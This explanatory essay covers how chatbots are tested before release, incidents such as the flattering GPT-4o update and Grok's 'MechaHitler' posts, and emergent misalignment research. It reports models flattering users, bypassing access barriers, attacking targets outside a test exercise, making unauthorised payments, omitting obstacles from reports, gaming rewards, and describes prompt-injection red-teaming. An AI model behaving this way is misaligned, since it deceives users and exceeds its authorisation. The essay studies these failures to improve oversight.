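# Testing chatbots before release: what developers can predict, what they miss, and what standard to hold them to

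## How chatbots are tested before release

Companies test how a new chatbot behaves before they let the public use it. The best-known chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) change these models often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each new version, the developer runs tests, weighs the results and decides whether to make it available to users, a step called release or deployment.

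A developer cannot skip the tests and read the answer in the program's code. The reason lies in how these models come about.

### How a chatbot is made

The first stage is pre-training. Engineers give a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, a huge quantity of text and have it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and style, but it makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

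Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, describes this stage in two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people and existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts and an algorithm adjusts it so that responses that score well on a set of reward signals become more likely and those that score poorly become less likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

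OpenAI also has to decide how much weight to give each signal. Suppose the model writes two replies to a user's business plan, one blunt and accurate, the other warmer and a little less accurate. If users' approval outweighs accuracy, training favours the warmer reply, and the same bias may then appear in conversations about medicine or poetry.

Newer models also learn to produce a chain of thought, which is working text written before the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the company's flagship model that September, describes using reinforcement learning to train this. OpenAI also trained Astra on many examples of how the company's written principles apply in particular situations, and aimed for the model's judgement to carry over to situations outside the examples.

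Developers have to run a language model and observe its responses to learn how it behaves, because no one writes rules such as "praise a poem only if it is good" into the program. With payroll software, by contrast, an engineer can find the line of code that determines how overtime is treated. Developers can give a language model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions it receives before each conversation, but training also shapes how it responds to those instructions.

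### The kinds of test

An evaluation is a test that runs a model on chosen inputs and scores its outputs. In the 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI lists the checks it made before a release, and its later system cards describe the current form of those checks. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks.

**Automated evaluations** make up most of the work. Developers assemble a fixed set of inputs on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general conversation, and a program or another model scores the replies. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. HealthBench Professional, for example, checks answers to clinicians' questions against a list of criteria. Long answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. Astra's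 answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the deduction and 64.7 after it. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5 after the deduction. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench figures nearly three weeks after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the test. Scores of this kind depend on the questions, criteria and deductions that people choose.

**Expert hands-on testing** is much less structured. OpenAI's own specialists spend significant time talking to each new model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". They know the company's behavioural guidelines well but also rely on taste, and they look for problems that the automated scores miss. Their findings are impressions, which are hard to weigh against a good score when a launch date is near.

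**Safety evaluations** can stop a release. In May 2025, OpenAI's evaluations focused on harm a malicious user might do with the model's help, and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those tests mostly to track progress. After the GPT-4o episode, it committed to letting such behavioural problems block a launch too.

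Safety tests have since become longer as well as broader. OpenAI tested Astra in extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with a simulated user responding to each of the model's messages. It scored all of those messages instead of only the last. Longer tests can give different results from single requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless replies to single requests slightly less often than the previous Opus model, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. In conversations of several turns, the new model did better on biological weapons and worse on tracking and surveillance. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic has since argued in a research paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show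 how a model behaves in real situations.

In **red teaming**, testers deliberately try to get the model to break its rules through role-play, misleading instructions or persistence. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages, according to the company's account in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Other models now carry out some of the attacks. In one of the Astra tests, an automated attacker reads each answer and changes its approach, and the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page. With 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks on Astra succeeded at least once, compared with 27.0%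 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

**Outside testing** is done by people who do not work for the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra very hard simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by contributing malicious code to a simulated public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Outside testers often work under tight limits. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days with Astra. It found little misbehaviour but judged that this was not substantial evidence either way, partly because the time was short and partly because the model often wrote in its chain of thought that it was being tested.

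**Small trials with real users** come last. After the safety checks, OpenAI gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their reactions with those of people using the current version. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. This is the only method in which ordinary users choose what to ask during the test. However, the test records only what the company chooses to measure, and a bad answer that a user enjoys counts in the model's favour.

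Developers no longer leave all of these checks until the end. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company's newest system card, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has separate sections on biological, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities, and one on whether the model conceals obstacles it met during a task. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI acknowledging that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

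### Capability and propensity

Some of these tests measure a model's capability, or what it can do, while others measure its propensity, or what it tends to do. A developer needs to know both because a model may be able to write a fraudulent email but almost never write one.

To measure a capability, testers try to bring out the model's best performance with careful prompts, tools or further training, a process called elicitation. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions on laboratory problems in virology, each with several statements to choose from, and gave credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. A group of 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and Astra scored 55.78%. Astra also declined to answer some questions, as expected from its safety training, and counting those refusals as correct raised its score to 63.11%. The difference of about seven points arose because a propensity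 (refusing) interfered with measuring a capability (knowing virology). To reduce this problem when measuring how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a variant of the model with reduced safety training.

OpenAI acknowledges that even a strong result of this sort is only a lower bound on what the model can do, since better prompts or more training might improve it. But a single clear success shows that the model can do the task.

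Propensity has no such shortcut, because it is a rate that depends on the situation. In one Astra evaluation, the model meets a barrier in the middle of an office task, such as an "access denied" message, and ought to respect it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, both at the highest reasoning setting. In another set of workplace tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases. The figure fell to 8.0% when OpenAI added the instructions that its users' agents normally receive about when to stop and ask for approval. Each figure describes the model's propensity under the conditions of that test, so neither is its one true propensity.

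Automated evaluations can measure either capability, as with the virology questions, or propensity, as with tests of deception. Hands-on testing and user trials mostly measure propensity, because they show how the model behaves when nobody is trying hard to get a particular result. Red teaming falls somewhere between the two. It shows what a determined attacker can get out of the model, which is a poor guide to what an ordinary user will see.

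### Aims, test results and forecasts

Developers make three kinds of statements about a model's behaviour that readers easily confuse. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a convenient example.

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish their aims for how their models should behave in a document called a model spec. OpenAI's spec, for example, discourages sycophancy. A spec doesn't show whether the model follows it. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan points out that publishing a spec without evidence may lead people to trust a model that does not follow it. He also finds that some aims have no clear test. For example, OpenAI discussed how GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, avoids destroying data, but did not clearly evaluate whether it pauses for approval when it should.

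A test result describes what the model did on particular inputs. Anthropic, for example, investigated sycophancy in its published alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 conversations where the user presented a weak business plan, the model might praise the plan in 40, or 4%. If the scoring was sound, that result would remain true of those conversations whatever happened after release.

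A forecast is about conversations that have not happened yet, so unlike the aim and the test result, it can turn out to be wrong about the world after release. For example, a developer might predict that between 15 and 30 of every 100,000 replies will flatter the user in the month after release. To get from the test result to this forecast, the developer has to assume how often real replies respond to weak plans. If one in 200 does, and the model flatters nobody else, a rate of 4% on such plans comes to 20 flattering replies per 100,000. If one in 20 does, the same 4% comes to 200. The forecast also assumes that real users' weak plans resemble the ones in the test, and that the model responds to them in the same way.

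Every decision to release a model involves a forecast of this kind, though usually nobody writes it down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, commits the company not to deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. Whoever concludes that the risk is small enough is predicting what people will do with the model and how it will respond. The decision to launch the flattering GPT-4o rested on the prediction that it would serve the wider public as well as the few trial users who had liked it. A decision not to release a model also involves a forecast. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, as the company's head of safety systems told CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing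 new model over safety concerns*, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. OpenAI was using test results to predict how the model would behave with customers.

System cards seldom predict how often a chatbot will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI built many of its safety tests for Astra around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and its system card warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The tests can show that Astra handles hard cases better than its predecessor, but not how often users will get a bad answer. OpenAI came closer to a forecast by having Astra redo the final step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Serious misbehaviour was flagged in 34 of them, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions against treating this result as a direct measure of safety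 outside the company, because its employees' work differs from its customers'.

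## Why released models surprise the people who built them

A released model surprises its developer when it behaves differently from what the developer expected. Take again the company that forecasts between 15 and 30 flattering replies in every 100,000. If it finds 25, users may still dislike those replies, but the company knew roughly what it was releasing. If it finds 200, the company didn't know its model as well as it thought, and the same is true if it finds 2, though that surprise would be welcome. Surprise in this sense measures how well a company knows its model, whether or not the model behaves well.

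Companies seldom write down their expectations, so anyone who examines a surprise afterwards has to infer them from what the company did and how it later explained itself. OpenAI, for instance, later said it had not announced its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Such explanations come from people who already know the outcome and have an interest in how the story sounds. They are still the best evidence on most incidents, because only the company knows what it tested and who raised doubts.

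Some surprises come before release, as when AI agents under test reached outside computer systems that their testers had believed were closed to them. Those that come after release fall into four kinds:

- An **unforeseen** behaviour is one that nobody at the company thought of. No test covers it, because nobody knew to write one.
- An **unmeasured** behaviour is one that the company knew about but left out of its release tests.
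- An **overruled** warning is a sign of trouble that someone noticed before release and the company judged too weak to act on.
- A **later change** alters the system after the tests are over. It may be a new instruction, a fault in the surrounding software or a change in the web pages that the model reads.

Each kind of surprise calls for a different remedy. A company can write a test for an unmeasured behaviour, as OpenAI set about doing for sycophancy after the GPT-4o update. It can also give testers more say in the decision to release and repeat its tests whenever it alters the system. Unforeseen behaviour is harder to deal with, because a company cannot write a test for something it has not thought of. It can only look at a wide range of conversations and hope to notice anything odd. Some incidents, including the GPT-4o update, belong to more than one kind.

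### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week.

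OpenAI at first blamed itself for paying too much attention to short-term feedback, but its fuller account of 2 May describes a combination of causes. For an update of this kind, engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, combine them into a single model and then evaluate that model for launch. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory, which carries information about a user between conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

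One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company also saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened in general. It called this an early assessment. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one change left out at a time and see when the flattery disappeared, and its account describes no such experiment.

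None of the checks before release stopped the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but no release test tracked sycophancy. The hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it either. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

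OpenAI knew about this kind of flattery and discouraged it in its model spec, but had no measure of it when deciding whether to release the model. It also overruled a warning from its testers, and some commentators mainly blame that decision. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic. He reckons that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them good. Researchers are used to trusting what they can measure, so he isn't surprised that OpenAI set aside a gut feeling.

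The lack of a sycophancy test seems a more basic failure than the decision to release the model. The testers had reported only that something about the model was off, not that it was flattering people. Lambert notes that odd models are common during development, so a company that held back every version a tester found strange would release very few. A poor sycophancy score would have made clear what the testers' vague remarks meant. Still, the lack of a test does not fully excuse the decision, because OpenAI employs these testers to find problems that don't show up in the scores.

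OpenAI knew about the flattery but had not fully recognised how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier. This made the flattery more dangerous, because overpraising a plan to stop taking medication could do far more harm than overpraising a poem.

### Bing, Grok and the goblins

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. At the launch Sarah Bird, who helped lead the company's responsible AI work, said Microsoft had developed a new way to use generative tools to identify risks (TechHQ, *ChatGPT*). Within days users were sharing hostile replies, including "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", which Willison (2023) quoted in the headline of *Bing*.

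After a week, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that Bing could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not designed. It suggested that very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model at times copies the user's tone. Some people had chatted with it for two hours. Microsoft had built the chatbot to help people search, and admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using it for "social entertainment". It soon limited each session to five queries.

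On this account, Microsoft foresaw neither the long conversations nor the behaviour that came with them. But it did not say whether its testers had tried sessions of that length. If they had discussed long sessions and left them out of testing, the behaviour would count as unmeasured rather than unforeseen. User ratings gave little warning. In the same week, 71% of users gave Bing's AI-written answers a thumbs-up, but a figure like that can stay high while a small number of long conversations go badly.

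Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong because of a later change. On 8 July 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, where it replies to users' posts. xAI traced the cause to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update accidentally restored instructions xAI had stopped using, and that these instructions changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. They were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. The company then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

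xAI described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If its account is right, that is true of what changed, but it is less true of what Grok wrote. The old instructions led to praise of Hitler only in combination with habits the model had from training. Musk himself said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a propensity of the model. xAI could have looked for that propensity before release by testing the model under a variety of bad instructions.

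A surprise can also come from outside the company's own software. That month, xAI reported two more problems, both with its new model Grok 4 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The model has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The meme was about a week old, so no test run before it appeared could have included it. Also, when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it searched for the opinions of xAI or Musk and tried to match them. A tester could have found this second problem by asking the same question, so it looks like an unforeseen behaviour.

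The Bing and Grok incidents came to light within days, but OpenAI needed months to understand why its GPT-5-series models kept mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. After users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look especially alarming.

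Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI examined the training process and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

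OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The company thinks the habit then grew because some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, were used as examples in later supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model more inclined to use the word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

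OpenAI did not foresee the goblins at first, but after November 2025 it knew about them and had counted them. Its mistake then was to expect that they would stay a minor quirk. By GPT-5.5 they were hardly a surprise, since that model had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, the company's coding tool, and OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid them.

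### Rewards and combined changes

In both of OpenAI's cases, the company rewarded a proxy for what it wanted. It encouraged helpful answers partly by rewarding those that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and a playful style by rewarding answers that its scoring method rated as playful. Some answers scored highly for the wrong reason, and training favoured those too. A badly targeted reward also led to "calculator hacking", GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser to do sums as if it were searching.

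Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Someone asking about their own business plan has a stake in the answer that an outside judge does not. Lambert also infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and used its predictions as the reward. A chatbot can learn to exploit such a model's errors by producing replies that the model rates highly but a careful reader would not.

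One reason the A/B test failed to reveal the flattery is that it relied partly on users' ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. If users tend to reward flattery, their ratings both train the model to flatter and improve its results in the test. A measure not used in training would have been a better check.

Changes to a model's rewards can also interact, so that several harmless changes add up to a harmful one. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward signal scores a frank reply 10 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the balance 4 points towards flattery. The frank reply still scores 6 points higher with one change in place and 2 points higher with two. With all three, the flattering reply scores 2 points higher, and training begins to push the model towards flattery. An engineer who tested each change alone would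 have seen a slightly warmer model and no reason to worry.

Ten changes can be combined in 1,023 ways, which is too many to test, but a company only needs to test the combination it releases. OpenAI evaluated the combined GPT-4o model before launch. The interaction between changes may explain how the flattery arose, but the company missed the flattery because none of those evaluations tested for it. Lambert attributes this to OpenAI having made its training more complicated faster than it expanded its tests.

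### Emergent misalignment

The goblins spread from one personality to the whole of ChatGPT. Researchers call this kind of spread generalisation. Developers depend on it because they train a model on a limited set of examples and count on it to behave sensibly elsewhere. But generalisation can also spread behaviour the developer never meant to teach.

Betley and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in a paper first released in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for Python code with a reply containing an undisclosed security weakness. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), a summary in Japanese from the journal's publisher, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80%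 of the time, as its training would suggest. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical reflections, it answered that humans should be enslaved by AI. It sometimes gave harmful or violent advice in response to other questions. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

They also ran two comparisons, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough. The model's behaviour elsewhere seems to have depended on what the examples implied about why an assistant would write such code.

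Before publication, the team took the unusual step of recording what other people expected. It gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. According to the team, quoted in Boing Boing (2025), the researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. After publication, a number of people on Twitter claimed the result was obvious. In a reply reproduced in *On Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, who had announced the findings, said that people who did not know the results had not expected them. The team ran the survey itself, and the answers may have depended on what else was on the list. The survey is still better evidence than anyone's recollection of what they expected, and it shows how quickly a surprising result can come to seem predictable.

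In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI then tested how widely the effect occurs by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, but correct advice on the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors, which are harder for developers to find in training data, produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

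They also found the effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. Some of these models wrote in their chains of thought about taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". The researchers identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They argue that the model learned such characters from its pre-training text, and that narrow training on bad answers makes it more likely to act like them.

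The researchers in these experiments made the training data bad on purpose, so the results show what can happen in training more than what usually happens. Wang and colleagues found weaker effects under more realistic conditions. A model trained on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned. A model fine-tuned on natural data written by people became broadly misaligned only if it had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned before fine-tuning.

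Work from 2026 confirms that the effect exists but gives reasons to distrust any single figure for it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, each of which wrote 1,344 replies to prompts outside the subject of its fine-tuning. The share of misaligned replies was 26.8% for the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 34.5% for bad financial advice and 27.3% for bad sports advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that such rates shift substantially when researchers rescore the same replies with a different judge or cut-off. The effect also varies by model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a replication attempt in which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 openly available models.

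The evidence on repairing the damage is also mixed. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with only 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery in a smaller model, after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, and the recovered model then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites a finding that three common remedies reduce misalignment but leave some that appears only when the prompt contains particular cues, so a developer who tested the repaired model without those cues would think the problem was gone.

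Some researchers now argue that the effect should not be surprising. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted where it would appear by examining the model before the harmful fine-tuning. A language model converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, and the distance between two lists indicates how similarly the model treats the two prompts. The researchers measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average of the harmful training examples. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers to it tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the prompts perfectly. Changing the format of the training examples, such as by turning advice into code, greatly changed the rate of misalignment even though the content stayed the same. Zhang,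 Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

The correlation makes the method look somewhat more precise than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the model that gave the best result, so predictions for a single prompt would be less reliable. The method also estimates where harm will appear from a dataset already known to be bad, whereas OpenAI did not know that its Nerdy reward favoured goblins and so had no reason to look. Still, measuring the model might have let the researchers in the 2025 survey partly predict surprises that they could not have foreseen from intuition.

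### Users who behave unlike testers

Even a developer that understood its model perfectly would still have to predict how people will use it. Bing's testers may have asked only a few questions at a time, while some users chatted with it for two hours. Lambert suspects that many people at the leading labs have a distorted view of their own products because they use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models and rarely see what an average user sees.

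Memory makes a chatbot's behavior harder to predict, because two people can type the same question into ChatGPT and receive different answers depending on what it has stored about each of them. Developers have to invent users with plausible histories to test this properly, and Lambert considers it almost impossible to cover the normal range. Rare uses also add up across a large audience. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025, so if only one in 10,000 did something that no tester had tried, that was 50,000 people a week.

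Microsoft concluded from its first week with Bing that a company cannot improve such a product "solely in the lab". This conclusion suited Microsoft, which had just released one, and its own example only partly supports it. A tester could have asked Bing 15 questions in an afternoon, but Microsoft did not know that many people would want to. To learn that, it needed either real users or records of how people had used a similar product, and in 2023 it had few such records. A company that already runs a popular chatbot has many past conversations on which it can test a new model before release.

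## Predicting behaviour as a test of the developer

Some AI safety researchers propose that, before releasing a model, developers forecast the results of tests they have not yet run. Anyone could later check written forecasts against the results. Unlike an ordinary evaluation, which scores the model, this would score the developer, because the accuracy of its forecasts would indicate how well it understands its model. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) calls this a prediction evaluation.

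### From understanding to prediction

The idea grew out of a worry about ordinary tests. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger accepted that testers can measure a model's dangerous capabilities by watching what it does, but doubted that they could tell in the same way whether its aims are good. A capable model with bad aims might behave well whenever it was tested, and catching it could be harder than training an honest model. He also feared that governments would settle on behavioural tests by outside auditors. Models that passed would then be considered safe, and companies would have little reason to do more.

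Hubinger proposed examining the developers instead. They would have to show that they understood "what sort of model they got and why they got it", and the requirement would become stricter as models became more capable. He admitted that nobody knew how to demonstrate such understanding, and discussed several possible methods. One was to ask developers to predict how their model would generalise to situations they had not tested.

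He was not convinced by it. A developer might predict everyday behaviour well and still fail to predict the rare behaviour that matters most, which testers may have no way of triggering. It might also predict well without understanding anything, for instance by training a similar model and watching what it does. In a follow-up comment, he suggested a weaker standard under which companies would have to explain failures after they occur. OpenAI would do fairly well by that standard on the goblins and less well on the flattering GPT-4o, for which it gave only a tentative explanation.

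A few months later, Turner (2023), in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, proposed a concrete and extremely strict test of prediction. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A government would supply prompts, and the developer would have to predict those probabilities without running the model, keeping its average error below a fixed limit. The developer could use other AI systems for help only if it could predict them equally well. Turner thought developers probably couldn't pass this test without serious effort, even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

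He at first presented the test as sufficient grounds for releasing a powerful model, but dropped that claim after criticism in the comments. In March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of the whole proposal because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the scenario in which a model hides bad aims by behaving well.

### Chan's procedure

Chan asks for much less than Turner did. The developer predicts the results of tests and does not have to predict the model's exact words. A good score counts as evidence about the developer, and does not by itself entitle it to release anything. Chan's main example is a hypothetical licensing system in which a company needs a regulator's approval to release a high-risk model:

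1. The developer tests its model and submits the results.
2. The regulator writes a new set of tests. They cover the same kind of task but may use a wider variety of inputs.
3. The regulator puts the developer in a monitored setting where it cannot run the new tests on the model, and describes the tests in detail.
4. For each test, the developer answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the model will succeed.
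5. The regulator or the developer runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.
6. If the developer did little better than chance, the regulator may ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release or block the release until the developer predicts better.

How hard the results are to predict depends on how far the new tests differ from the old ones. If they are nearly identical, the developer can simply repeat its earlier results. Chan suggests giving the model different tools, such as web search, or even changing the task. If the first tests measured whether the model could help make certain chemical weapons, the new ones could cover others.

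The regulator also has to decide how much the developer may know and do. It could limit the time or computing power for making predictions, or describe the tests only in outline. Loose limits would let a developer run tests very close to the hidden ones and submit the results as its predictions, but very tight limits would make even a well-understood model impossible to predict. Chan does not say where to set the limits, but he suggests that developers find out by running low-stakes versions of the exercise internally, where staff have less reason to cheat.

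### Scoring the predictions

Suppose a regulator writes 100 new tests for a model that has sometimes praised weak business plans. In each test, a user presents a different piece of flawed work, such as a floor plan or a wedding speech. The developer predicts whether the model will point out the flaw, and is right 84 times. Tossing a coin would be right about 50 times and almost never as many as 84, so the developer appears to know its model well.

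But suppose the model pointed out the flaw in 80 of the 100 tests. Anyone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 80. Chan suggests exposing this problem by comparing the developer's predictions with those of outsiders who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the amount of computing used in training. An outsider who has noticed that large models usually spot such flaws might answer "yes" throughout. The developer is then only four tests ahead, having disagreed with the outsider on 12 tests and been right on 8 of them. If the developer had been equally likely to be right or wrong on each of those 12, it would have got at least 8 right about one time in five.

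The total also does not show which kind of mistake the developer made. The model flattered the user in 20 tests, of which the developer predicted 8 and missed 12. The developer also predicted flattery in 4 tests where it did not occur. Chan notes that overestimating a model's safety may do more harm than underestimating it, so a regulator would want to see the two kinds of error separately.

Yes-or-no answers don't show how confident the developer was. A regulator could ask for probabilities instead and score them by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.69 whatever happens, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.

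Carlini's *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023) is an online game that used this rule to score the public's predictions of how likely GPT-4 was to answer each question correctly. On 26 of the 28 questions in Carlini's results, the players' average loss was above 0.69, so they would have done better on average by entering 50% every time. The questions leaned towards surprising successes and failures, and a few very confident wrong predictions can greatly worsen an average. Even so, the result suggests that having used a chatbot does not make someone good at predicting how it will perform.

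### From further tests to real use

The argument for prediction evaluations assumes that a company should know how its model will behave before releasing it. Tests alone cannot show this, because users will always try things that the tests did not cover. For example, Chan notes that after GPT-3's release, people discovered that it did much better on many tasks when prompted to reason step by step. A company therefore has to use what it learns from tested situations to predict behaviour in untested ones, and a prediction evaluation checks whether it can.

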